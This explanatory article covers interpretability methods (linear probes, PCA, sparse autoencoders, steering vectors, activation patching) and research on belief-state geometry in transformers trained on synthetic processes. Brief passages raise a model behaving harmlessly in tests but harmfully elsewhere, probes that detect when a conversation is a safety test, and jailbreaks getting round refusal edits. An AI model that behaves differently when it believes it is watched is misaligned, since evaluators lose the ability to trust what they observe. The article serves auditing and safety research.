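# What Analyses of Language Model Activations Can Show About Controllable Behaviour

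## What are activations, and how are they read and changed?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities through billions of arithmetic operations, which produce unlabelled lists of numbers along the way. An activation is the list that the network computes at one layer and one position in the text. Interpretability research studies what activations contain, and a branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, studies how they produce the model's behaviour.

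Activations are of practical interest because developers and outside evaluators mostly judge a model by its outputs, and a model can give harmless outputs in every test they run but may still give harmful ones elsewhere. If activations carry traces of what a model picked up in training, an auditor could look for them there. If changing an activation changes behaviour predictably, an operator could correct a model without retraining it. Activations are also of theoretical interest because mathematics sometimes predicts their structure. For example, an ideal predictor of text would have to keep track of its beliefs about the hidden process that generates the text. It is harder to determine whether finding such structure helps anyone audit or steer a model.

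### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces beginners to the inside of a model with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in how they split text, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same for every token. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, the list has 1,600 entries.

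A stack of layers revises these vectors, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. At the final token, "of", it forms weighted averages of material from that position and the earlier ones, which is how anything about the Colosseum gets to the place where the model has to predict a city. Later positions are off limits, so the activation at "Colosseum" cannot depend on the word "city". The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, applies the same nonlinear transformation at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

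new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP works on the vector after attention has added to it. There is also a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which most accounts leave out of the formula. At any point in the stack, the vector equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. This running total is called the residual stream. The practice of treating it as a shared channel that each component reads from and writes to goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

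The residual stream is a convenient place to work because later layers take all their input from it, so an edit there can affect everything downstream. Its individual entries, however, are hard to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that no operation in the residual stream singles out one coordinate from another. A concept may therefore lie along a direction that mixes all 1,600 numbers, and a researcher will usually learn very little from any single entry. This is why nearly every tool described below works with directions.

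After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

For the Colosseum prompt, a competent model gives most of the probability to "Rome". The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A chat window doesn't show this loop or the next-token distributions that the model computes at every position of the prompt, not just at the end.

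### Reading activations

The simplest reading tool is the linear probe. Suppose a researcher runs ten thousand film reviews through a model and stores, for each one, the activation *a* at some layer together with a known value *y*, say the number of stars the reviewer gave. The probe is the formula

prediction = W*a* + c

where W is a matrix of weights and c a constant. Least squares fits them: the researcher chooses the W and c that make the sum of squared differences between prediction and *y* as small as possible. When *y* is a single number, W has a single row, and that row is itself a direction in the space of activations. The prediction then depends only on how far the activation reaches along it. For categories such as "positive" and "negative", a softmax on top turns the outputs into probabilities. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding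 intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, which take a reading at many places without disturbing what they measure.

A probe has to be scored on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit it. A probe on GPT-2-XL has 1,600 weights and a constant, so it can generally match 1,601 examples exactly even if the star ratings are random numbers. That fit would not predict the ratings of new reviews. The usual score for numerical targets is R², which equals one minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of *y* from its mean. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

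A linear probe's score reflects how easily a variable can be read from an activation, rather than how much information the activation holds. Alain and Bengio point out that a network's layers can only keep or lose information about the input, never add to it, but they can put it into a more convenient form. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same kind of file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture is useful to someone facing the lion. A high score shows that a weighted sum is enough to recover the variable, but a nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails. However, Barez and colleagues warn that a more flexible probe may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the activation.

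A probe needs to know what it is looking for. Principal component analysis (PCA) does not. It takes a collection of activations, subtracts their mean ā, and finds the direction p₁ along which they vary most, then the direction p₂ of greatest remaining variation at right angles to p₁, and so on. Keeping the first k directions gives an approximation of each activation:

*a* ≈ ā + Σᵢ (pᵢ · (*a* − ā)) pᵢ, for i from 1 to k

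When k is two or three, the coefficients pᵢ · (*a* − ā) can be plotted, and researchers who suspect that a set of activations lies on a triangle or a circle often start with such a plot. Principal component analysis assumes that directions with more variance are more important, but a variable that strongly affects the output may account for very little of the variance, or may matter only in certain contexts. The method also requires its directions to be at right angles, which is a limitation because the concepts people care about tend to be correlated.

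PCA also cannot return more directions than an activation has entries, and many researchers suspect that models store far more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is the superposition hypothesis. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool built for that case. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary:

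z = f(E*a* + b), and then â = Dz

Here E and b are learned parameters, f sets negative values to zero, and each column of D is one direction, or feature. The entries of z are the strengths with which the features are active, and â is the reconstruction. If the dictionary is sixteen times as long as the activation, an SAE on GPT-2-XL has 25,600 features. Training makes the following quantity small, on average over a large body of text:

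‖*a* − â‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The left-hand term rewards accuracy. The right-hand term penalises activity in z, so most of its entries end up at zero for any given token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. Designers usually fix the length of the columns of D, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making z any sparser. Some newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

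An SAE does not label the features it finds. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages where a feature is most active and proposes a label, such as "Italian cities", as a hypothesis about when the feature is active. The list of features is itself uncertain. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position* that many different dictionaries can reach similar values of the training objective, so the one an SAE finds may not match the units in which the model computes.

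### Changing activations

Reading an activation does not affect the model. To find out whether anything depends on the activation, a researcher has to change it and run the remaining layers.

One way is to add something. The researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in one property, for instance polite requests and rude ones, and records the activations for both at the same layer. The steering vector s is the mean activation over the polite set minus the mean over the rude set. While the model runs on some new prompt, the researcher replaces *a* with

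*a* + αs

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards rudeness. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, build the vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses averages over many pairs, which gives accidents of wording a chance to cancel out. The researcher still has to choose the layer, and whether to add the vector at every token position or only at some. The vector need not come from a difference of means, either. The weights of a linear probe can serve as s, and so can an SAE feature. Reading tools, in other words, supply candidates for steering, and much of the hope that people place in them rests on those candidates working.

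Another way to change an activation is to replace it with one from a different run, which researchers call activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it with two landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the activation at one chosen layer and position with the saved one, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the probability moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried information about which landmark the sentence names, and the later layers used it. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is at each stage.

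The choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment tests. If the source is an Italian version of the sentence, the replacement tests where the model represents the language. If the two prompts are "The Colosseum is in the country of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", it tests which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. A researcher can also replace only the component of an activation along a probe's direction, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged.

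Ablation removes something and puts nothing specific in its place. In its crudest form the researcher sets an activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to use the average activation over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning to the model. Both are blunt instruments: the activation in the middle of the Colosseum sentence also reflects that the text is English and that a place name should follow, and ablation wipes out all of it at once. A narrower form removes a single direction w and keeps the rest:

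*a* − ((*a* · w) / ‖w‖²) w

A made-up model with two numbers per activation shows the difference between adding a direction and removing it. Its activations average (2, 1) on polite prompts and (0, 1) on rude ones, so s = (2, 0). For a new prompt with activation (1, 3), steering with α = 0.5 gives (2, 3), while ablating the direction s gives (0, 3). Both operations leave the second number unchanged.

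### Readable, used and controllable

These tools support different claims about a variable, and the everyday phrase "the model represents X" blurs them together.

A variable is *readable* if a probe can recover it from activations it was not trained on. For example, when someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru, a probe might well recover from the activations whether the person writes British or American English, even though the answer is Lima either way.

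A variable is *used* if the model's output depends on it. For example, a model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is" because the subject is plural. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation at "keys" with the activation at "key" from "The key to the cabinet", and "is" becomes more likely than "are". The two prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so the output depended on that variable through that activation.

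A variable is *controllable* if changing it changes behaviour as intended. For example, an operator who adds a politeness vector to a customer-service bot may want replies that become politer as the steering strength α increases but still address the customer's problem. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measure part of this in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. For multiple-choice questions, they take the logit of the answer that shows the desired trait minus the logit of the answer that does not, average this difference over the test questions, and plot the average against α. Steerability is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. A slope of zero means that increasing α produces no overall change in the average. The slope does not measure unwanted side effects, and a vector could raise politeness while ruining the grammar.

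Information in a model's activations may be readable, used by the model, or controllable, but none of these properties guarantees another, and researchers have found cases where they occur separately. Information left in the residual stream by earlier processing can be readable even though no later layer uses it. A model can also use a variable stored in a form that no single vector changes cleanly, so that method can't control it. Conversely, strong enough steering can produce a behaviour through activations that no ordinary text would produce. Joshi and colleagues say that steering finds a "control handle", which they distinguish from a variable the model uses in its own computation.

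The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates questions of association, of intervention and of what would have happened otherwise, and claims about activations can be sorted the same way, by the kind of evidence each needs. Refusal is an example. If a probe can predict from the activations at one layer whether a model will refuse a request, that is an association, and it supports the claim that refusal is readable at that layer. If editing the activations makes refusals more frequent, that is an intervention, and it supports a claim about this edit under the conditions of the test. It does not show that the edit will hold up against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. Someone investigating a harmful answer after the fact wants to know what change would have made the model refuse that same prompt. This is a counterfactual question, and answering it requires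 further assumptions about what stays fixed.

An auditor sometimes needs only to read information from a model's activations. An alarm that goes off when activations look like those of a known bad behaviour is useful if it goes off at the right times, and Barez and colleagues defend probes for this purpose while rejecting them as evidence of mechanism. If a probe can tell from a model's activations whether a conversation is a safety test, this does not show that the model behaves well because it recognises the test. To show that, someone would have to change the variable the probe reads and see whether the behaviour changes with it. A failed probe is also weak grounds for clearing a model, since the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract.

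Someone who wants to steer a model needs reliability more than an explanation. If adding the vector s made every reply more polite and harmed nothing, the operator would have little reason to care whether the model itself computes with a politeness variable. But nobody can test s on every prompt in advance. Evidence that the model uses such a variable in the same way across many kinds of text would be one reason to expect s to work on untested prompts.

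## What must a predictor of sequences keep track of?

A linear probe needs a target, but one chosen by a person, such as a star rating, may be of no use to the model. Researchers can instead derive a target from the source of the data, using theory older than language models. They work out what an ideal predictor would have to remember about the tokens so far. For simple sources, they can do this precisely enough to draw the result, then look for the same shape in a network's activations.

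### A source with hidden states

The theory starts from a hidden Markov model, a source that is always in one of a fixed set of states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

A set of matrices, one matrix T(x) for each token x, fully describes the source. The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. The entries in row i add up to one across all the matrices, because the source always emits some token and moves to some state.

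An observer who knows the matrices can still only guess at the current state. The belief state η is that guess, written as a row of probabilities with one entry per hidden state. When token x arrives, the observer replaces η with

η' = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The product ηT(x) weighs every route by which the source could have emitted x, and its entry for state j is the probability that the source emits x and ends up in j. Multiplying by the column of ones adds these entries up, which gives the total probability of x. Dividing by that total leaves a set of probabilities that again sum to one. The formula is Bayes' rule applied once per token, and its denominator is also the observer's forecast for x. The update needs only the old belief and the new token, so the observer can forget the rest of the past.

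Before seeing any tokens, an observer who knows that the source has been running for a long time assigns each state a probability equal to the share of time the source spends in it. Every later belief is also a set of probabilities for the states, which can be drawn as a point in a simplex. For three states, the simplex is a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the source is in a particular state.

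### The Zero-One-Random process

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. From state S0 it emits 0 and moves to S1. From S1 it emits 1 and moves to SR. From SR it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S0. With the states in the order S0, S1, SR, the rows of T(0) are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1/2, 0, 0), and the rows of T(1) are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 0, 0).

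The observer starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the first token is 1. The probability that the source was in S1 and emitted a 1 is 1/3 × 1, and it would now be in SR. The probability that it was in SR and emitted a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2, and it would now be in S0. So ηT(1) = (1/6, 0, 1/3), and dividing by the sum of 1/2 gives the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 follows, ηT(0) = (1/3, 1/3, 0), and dividing by the sum of 2/3 gives (1/2, 1/2, 0).

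If the tokens come in the other order, 0 and then 1, the belief after the 0 is (1/3, 2/3, 0). S0 cannot emit a 1, so the 1 must have come from S1, and the belief becomes (0, 0, 1). The observer now knows that the next token will be a random bit.

| Tokens seen | Belief over S0, S1, SR | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
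| 1, then 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, then 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the token after it. After 0 then 1, the source will emit a random bit and then certainly a 0. After 1 then 0, the second token will be a 0 only if the source is in S1 and the random bit comes up 0, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

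A predictor scored only on the next token could therefore merge these beliefs without making its current prediction worse, but its prediction one step later would be worse. Shai and colleagues give this as the reason training on next-token prediction should produce more than next-token information, because a distinction that does not affect the current prediction may affect a later one. The argument is strongest for a predictor that carries a single running state forward, since it cannot recover a distinction once that state has dropped it. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so the argument applies less strongly to any one of its activations.

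### Why prediction takes more states than generation

Working through every possible sequence in this way gives seven beliefs for the Zero-One-Random process. Three are the corners of the triangle. The other four occur only while the observer is still working out where the source is in its cycle, which takes at most three tokens. The seven beliefs, together with the tokens that lead from one to another and the probabilities of those tokens, form another hidden Markov model, called the mixed-state presentation. It generates the same sequences as the original source, but its states are the observer's beliefs about which state the source is in.

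So an observer needs seven states to predict a source that has three. The gap can be much wider. Shai and colleagues also use a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. This process has five hidden states and 36 belief states. The source is always in exactly one of its hidden states, but the observer has to infer which one and can be partly informed in many different ways.

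In some cases the inference never ends. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) considers an observer who faces either a source that emits only 1s or a fair coin. A single 0 proves that the source is the coin, but a run of 1s never rules the coin out. If the two were equally likely at the start, the odds against the coin after n 1s are 2ⁿ to 1. Each additional 1 produces a new belief, so tracking the combination of these two very simple sources requires infinitely many beliefs.

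In these examples, an observer who has identified the hidden state can keep following it, because the current state and the next token determine the next state. Sources with this property are called unifilar. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) shows what happens without it, using a source with two states, X and Y. From X, the source emits the token a, then stays or moves to Y with equal probability. From Y, it either emits a and stays or emits b and returns to X, again with equal probability. The observer knows the source is in X after a b, but can't tell whether it has moved once the next a appears. The probability the observer assigns to X falls to 1/2, then 1/3, and is 1/(n + 1) after n a's. The observer therefore has to count the a's since the last b, and that count has no upper limit.

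### Mess3 and its fractal

For most sources that are not unifilar, the beliefs do not even form a countable sequence like this. The standard example is Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C, one matching each state. In Shai and colleagues' version, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075, so the first entry of T(A) is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765.

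Starting from the uniform belief, an A moves the observer's belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A moves it to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), whereas a B would have moved it to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The observer is never certain, because the tokens are noisy and the source may have just moved. Even an endless run of A's raises the belief in the first state only to about 0.989. Old tokens also never lose their influence entirely. Different sequences generally lead to different beliefs, and there are 59,049 sequences of ten tokens.

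These beliefs are spread very unevenly over the triangle. After an A, the belief in the first state is at least 0.374, even if the observer had previously ruled that state out. The update for A therefore maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one towards the A corner, and B and C do the same at their own corners. None of the small triangles reaches the centre, where all three beliefs are 1/3, so there is a hole in the middle apart from the starting point. The next token shrinks the whole figure, including the hole, into one of the three corners, which leaves a smaller and slightly distorted hole there. Further tokens repeat this at ever finer scales. Jurgens and Crutchfield identify the procedure as an iterated function system, a small set of shrinking maps applied repeatedly, which is a well-known way to produce fractals.

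*Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines*, a 2020 paper on recovering such states from data, describes the Mess3 beliefs as a Sierpinski gasket. This is the figure left after cutting the middle out of a triangle, then out of each remaining triangle, and so on. The resemblance is loose, because the three small triangles overlap. In *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) plotted 21,523,360 beliefs for a noisier version of Mess3, one for every sequence of up to fifteen tokens. They estimated the fractal dimension of this set of beliefs at about 1.9, compared with 1.58 for an exact gasket and 2 for a filled triangle.

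No finite device can store a point in such a set exactly, but it may not need to. Marzen and Crutchfield divide the simplex into small boxes and treat all beliefs in one box as the same. The loss in predictive power shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the boxes, because nearby beliefs give nearly the same probability to every possible future. A network can therefore predict almost perfectly while holding only an approximate position in the triangle, so researchers should look for a blurred copy of the whole figure in its activations.

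### Defining a state by what it predicts

The mathematician David Blackwell studied these distributions over hidden states in the 1950s, in work on the randomness of such sources. Computational mechanics, the theory since built around them, came out of physics. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces it to methods for finding chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids. The theory's central definition, which does not mention hidden states, is that two pasts belong to the same causal state if each possible future has the same probability after both.

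Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the causal state is the best possible summary of the past. Replacing a past with its causal state loses no predictive information, since by definition the probabilities of all futures stay the same. Any other summary that predicts equally well cannot group pasts from different causal states together, because its forecast would then be an average of different forecasts, which leaves more uncertainty than knowing which one applies. Such a summary can only divide the causal states more finely, so the causal state can be worked out from it and it needs at least as much memory. If it needs exactly as much, its states are the causal states under other names, except possibly for pasts that have probability zero.

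The result applies to every predictor, whatever it is made of, but only for prediction of the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a predictor of only the next few tokens could merge some causal states and do equally well. The result also does not specify the format in which the information is stored. If a network's stored numbers allow perfect prediction of the whole future, some function must recover the causal state from them, but the proof does not show that this function is linear.

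For the Zero-One-Random process, the causal states are the three corners of the triangle. More generally, the beliefs that keep recurring after a long run of tokens correspond to the causal states, provided the hidden Markov model has no redundant parts. Splitting SR into two identical copies would add a fourth entry to the belief, but how the probability was divided between the copies would not affect any prediction. Many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, so a researcher has to choose one to compute beliefs. Shai and colleagues expect networks to reflect a minimal one.

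A similar idea appears in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh build on earlier work by Herbert Jaeger and by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire. They propose describing a system's state entirely through predictions about what an agent could observe. Each prediction is about a test, which is a sequence of actions and observations. The test's value is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests is a predictive state representation if their values are enough to work out the value of every other test.

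They prove that a system with n hidden states never needs more than n tests, even if the value of every other test has to be a weighted sum of the values of the chosen ones. Each test has some probability of success from each hidden state, which gives a list of n numbers. At most n such lists can be linearly independent, so every other list is a weighted sum of those. The value of a test is the dot product of the belief and the test's list, so the same weights work for the values.

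The Zero-One-Random process, which has no actions, shows how directly this ties beliefs to observable predictions. Let p be the probability that the next token is 0 and q the probability that the one after it is 0. Then

belief in SR = (2/3)(p + 2q − 1)

and similar formulas give the other two entries. With the values from the table, p = 1/2 and q = 1/4 give 0, and p = 1/2 and q = 1 give 1. Since the formulas are linear, a linear probe that can read these two forecasts from an activation can also read the belief. Finding beliefs in a network is for that reason weak evidence that it contains a copy of the source's machinery. It might hold only a set of forecasts that reach far enough ahead.

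### What a belief state offers to control

The belief state is a natural candidate for what governs a language model's behaviour, because the model samples its text from its own predictions and the belief state determines the probabilities of all continuations. An observer who knows the belief state cannot improve any forecast by learning more about the past.

The theory also predicts what an intervention should do. Suppose a network trained on the Zero-One-Random process has just read 1 and then 0, and a researcher replaces its belief with the one it would have after reading 0 and then 1. If the network uses the belief, its next-token forecast should stay at 50/50, but the probability of a 0 one step later should rise from 1/4 to 1. A researcher who checked only the next token would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed. The theory also limits how strong an edit can be. Moving the belief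 from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (0, 0, 1) means adding (−1/2, −1/2, 1). Adding 1.5 times that change gives (−1/4, −1/4, 3/2), which is not a set of probabilities, so the theory makes no prediction about what the network would do.

How long an edit lasts depends on which part of the belief it changes. In Mess3 the source keeps moving, so its present state has little bearing on the distant future. If someone edits the belief of a perfect predictor of Mess3 and the predictor then generates text, the average effect of the edit shrinks by 15 per cent with every token, and less than a fifth remains after ten. Ray, Riechers and Shai, of the research group Simplex, argue that text for training language models comes from a great many sources, such as forum users and instruction manuals, and that a document usually sticks to one. A predictor then needs a weight for each source as well as a belief about the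 state within it. The active source never changes in such a mixture, so when a predictor generates its own text, an edit to these weights does not fade on average. Operators mostly want to control lasting properties like these, such as tone or honesty.

All of this assumes an optimal predictor. Real networks only approximate one, and the theorems do not show which distinctions an imperfect network will drop. Chat models have also been trained to give preferred answers, and what is best for prediction may not be best for producing those answers. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that it is easy to invent tasks for which the best rule of behaviour does not use causal states.

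It also assumes a known source, and in practice this is the harder condition to meet. Without the matrices T(x), we cannot compute the beliefs, so a probe has no target. Shai and colleagues observe that any collection of token sequences can be represented by some hidden Markov model, if it may have infinitely many states. The framework therefore applies to ordinary text in principle, but nobody can write down the model for it. They also expect the belief simplex for realistic data to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could hold its beliefs only in compressed form. The theory does not yet predict what the compression would keep.

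## Do networks trained on artificial sequences hold belief states?

Researchers who generate the training data know the matrices T(x), so they can compute the belief state for every input and check whether a network's activations contain it. Shai and colleagues did this for Mess3 in 2024, and later experiments build on that work.

### The fractal in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers per position. They trained it only on strings of A's, B's and C's, and only to predict the next token. They then ran every possible input through the network and paired the activation after the last layer with the belief an ideal observer would hold after the same tokens. Finally, they used least squares to fit a linear map from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities that make up that belief.

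Because the three probabilities sum to one, fitting the map amounts to choosing a plane in the 64-dimensional space. On that plane, the activations form the Mess3 fractal, with each input close to its theoretical position. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so the recovered probabilities are typically off by about 0.02.

The researchers gave the regression the fractal as its target, so the fit might have reproduced the shape whatever the activations contained. To test this, they kept the same target beliefs but paired each input with a belief that belonged to another input. The fitted map then sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, which is the average of all the targets and the best least squares can do when the activations carry no information about them. Fitting the map on 20 per cent of the inputs and testing it on the other 80 per cent gave an error similar to that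 of the full fit. Checkpoints saved during training show a blur that gradually sharpens into the fractal as the network's predictions improve, so the architecture alone does not produce the detail.

The researchers still chose the target, and the map discards everything in the activation outside its plane. The result shows that the beliefs can be read from the activation in a simple format, but not how much of the activation they account for.

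In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on the same source for ten million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error of the linear map kept falling, and so did the gap between the networks' predictions and the best possible ones. Another network trained for 100 million steps. Sometime after the first ten million, its fit to the ideal beliefs stopped improving, got worse, and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact beliefs, so training converges on a nearby arrangement that it can produce and may pass close to the exact beliefs on the way. If that is right, belief states are a very close but inexact description of what the network ends up representing.

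### Beyond the next token

Mess3 has a weakness as a test case. It has three tokens and three states, and the next-token forecast alone determines the belief. With the settings that Shai and colleagues used,

P(next token is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in the first state)

and the same formula holds for B and C with their own states. A network that predicts the next token well must therefore contain the belief in some form, even if it tracks nothing about the more distant future. What the linear fit adds is a finding about format. A transformer's last step turns activations into logits, which correspond to logarithms of the forecast probabilities, and nothing about that step guarantees that a linear map will recover the probabilities themselves.

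Shai and colleagues looked for information about later tokens in a transformer trained on the Random-Random-XOR process, in which two random bits are followed by a bit that depends on both. As in the Zero-One-Random process, many of the process's 36 belief states give the same next-token forecast and differ only in their forecasts of later tokens.

For each pair of belief states, Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the linear map placed the corresponding activations. They compared these distances with the distances between the true beliefs and with the distances between the next-token forecasts. The R² was 0.95 for the beliefs and 0.31 for the forecasts. For Mess3, both matches were good, as the formula above implies.

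The contrast between 0.95 and 0.31 is less informative than it looks, because the map was fitted to reproduce the beliefs. Any successful fit will produce distances that resemble belief distances, and for this process those differ from forecast distances anyway. The better evidence is the success of the fit, which could not have happened if the activations had merged contexts that share a forecast.

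However, the geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers into one list. They had expected it to be missing from the last layer, which only has to predict the next token and can drop every other distinction, but earlier layers also held only part of it. Combining layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier, so this is weaker evidence than the Mess3 result. It would also make the network harder to control, because an edit at one layer would change only part of the belief.

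A network can also predict well without representing belief states in a linear format. Shai and colleagues cite a hackathon project in which Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly, yet its belief states are not linearly readable. The linear format found in trained networks is therefore a result of training.

### How attention approximates the update

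The belief update is a step-by-step procedure in which each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention does not work that way. It handles all positions at once, and within a layer it can only add up contributions from earlier positions, each of which depends on what is stored at that position. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best belief would look like under this restriction. Their answer for the first layer is

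constrained belief = π + Σₛ (ηₛ − π)

where π is the belief before any tokens and ηₛ is what an observer would believe about the source's current state from the token at position s alone. Each token contributes its own correction, as if the others did not exist.

One of their Mess3 settings shows how this differs from the exact update. The source stays in its state with probability 0.7 and emits the matching token with probability 0.6. A single A moves the belief in the first state from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. With every further token, the source may change state, so the correction from that A shrinks to 0.55 times its previous size. After two A's, the sum is 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 = 0.747, while the exact belief is 0.735. After a long run of A's, the sum approaches 0.926, but the exact belief approaches only 0.818. The sum is too high because each new A adds 0.267 whatever the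 current belief, while in the exact update a token has less effect when it confirms what the observer already believes.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and applied principal component analysis to the residual stream after attention and again after the MLP. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the constrained beliefs and looked quite different from the true ones. After the MLP, they formed the familiar Mess3 figure. The weights were also consistent with this account. Attention to earlier tokens fell by the predicted factor per position, almost regardless of what the tokens were, and the vectors that attention added pointed towards the three corners of a triangle.

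They also tested sources that rarely stay in the same state. Suppose a source stays with probability 0.2 and moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.4. An A one step back is evidence that the source has left the first state, while an A two steps back is weak evidence that it has returned. The corrections alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative, so a single attention head (one of the units that compute these weighted sums) should not be able to produce them. Transformers with one head formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry for such sources and predicted worse. With two heads, the network used one for positive corrections and the other for negative ones.

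This is better evidence than a good regression, because principal component analysis uses no target and the theory correctly predicted when a network would need another head. However, the constrained formula fits well when the probability of the matching token is between 0.2 and 0.6 but less well outside that range, and the original experiment used 0.85. Piotrowski and colleagues also do not derive how the MLP turns one figure into the other.

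### Sources made of parts

A belief over hidden states becomes very large when a source has many independent parts. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and a belief over those has 242 free entries because the probabilities must sum to one. But if the processes are independent, the probability of any joint state is the product of five separate probabilities. Five separate beliefs with two free entries each are then enough, which reduces the 242 numbers to ten.

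*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two a transformer uses. The researchers ran three Mess3 processes alongside two copies of the Bloch Walk process, whose summary of the past also has two free entries. At every step they combined the five outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the data marked a token as having parts.

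Bloch Walk generalises the ordinary hidden Markov model by keeping the same form of update rule but allowing the vector it updates to have entries that aren't probabilities. In a July 2025 progress report, the research group Simplex describes networks trained on sources of this more general type that would need infinitely many states in an ordinary hidden Markov model. The networks' activations matched the small generalised description rather than the infinite ordinary one. Networks may therefore be better described as holding a compact set of numbers from which every forecast can be computed, with a belief over hidden states as the special case where those numbers are probabilities.

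In the five-process experiment, about 100 principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance in the activations before training, and 11 did so afterwards. In theory, separate beliefs about the five processes would need 10 components, and a joint belief would need 135. This network's residual stream had only 120 entries, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with 480 entries gave similar results.

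To see whether each process had its own directions, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues varied the output of one process while holding the other four fixed, and counted the dimensions in which the activations changed. If the processes shared no directions, the five counts would add up to the combined count for all five processes. After training, the sum was 14 and the combined count was 12, so the subspaces were nearly separate. The lookup table that turns tokens into vectors already had some of this structure. It had about twelve significant directions, just enough to encode the five hidden outputs separately.

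They then gave each token some chance of being replaced with a random one, which made separate beliefs about the five processes inadequate. An observer cannot tell whether a given token is real, but a real token carries information about all five processes at once. Later evidence that the token was accurate about one process therefore makes it more likely to be accurate about the others, and separate beliefs cannot record that connection. At every noise level, the networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded into more dimensions at high noise levels, but stayed close to ten when one token in five was replaced.

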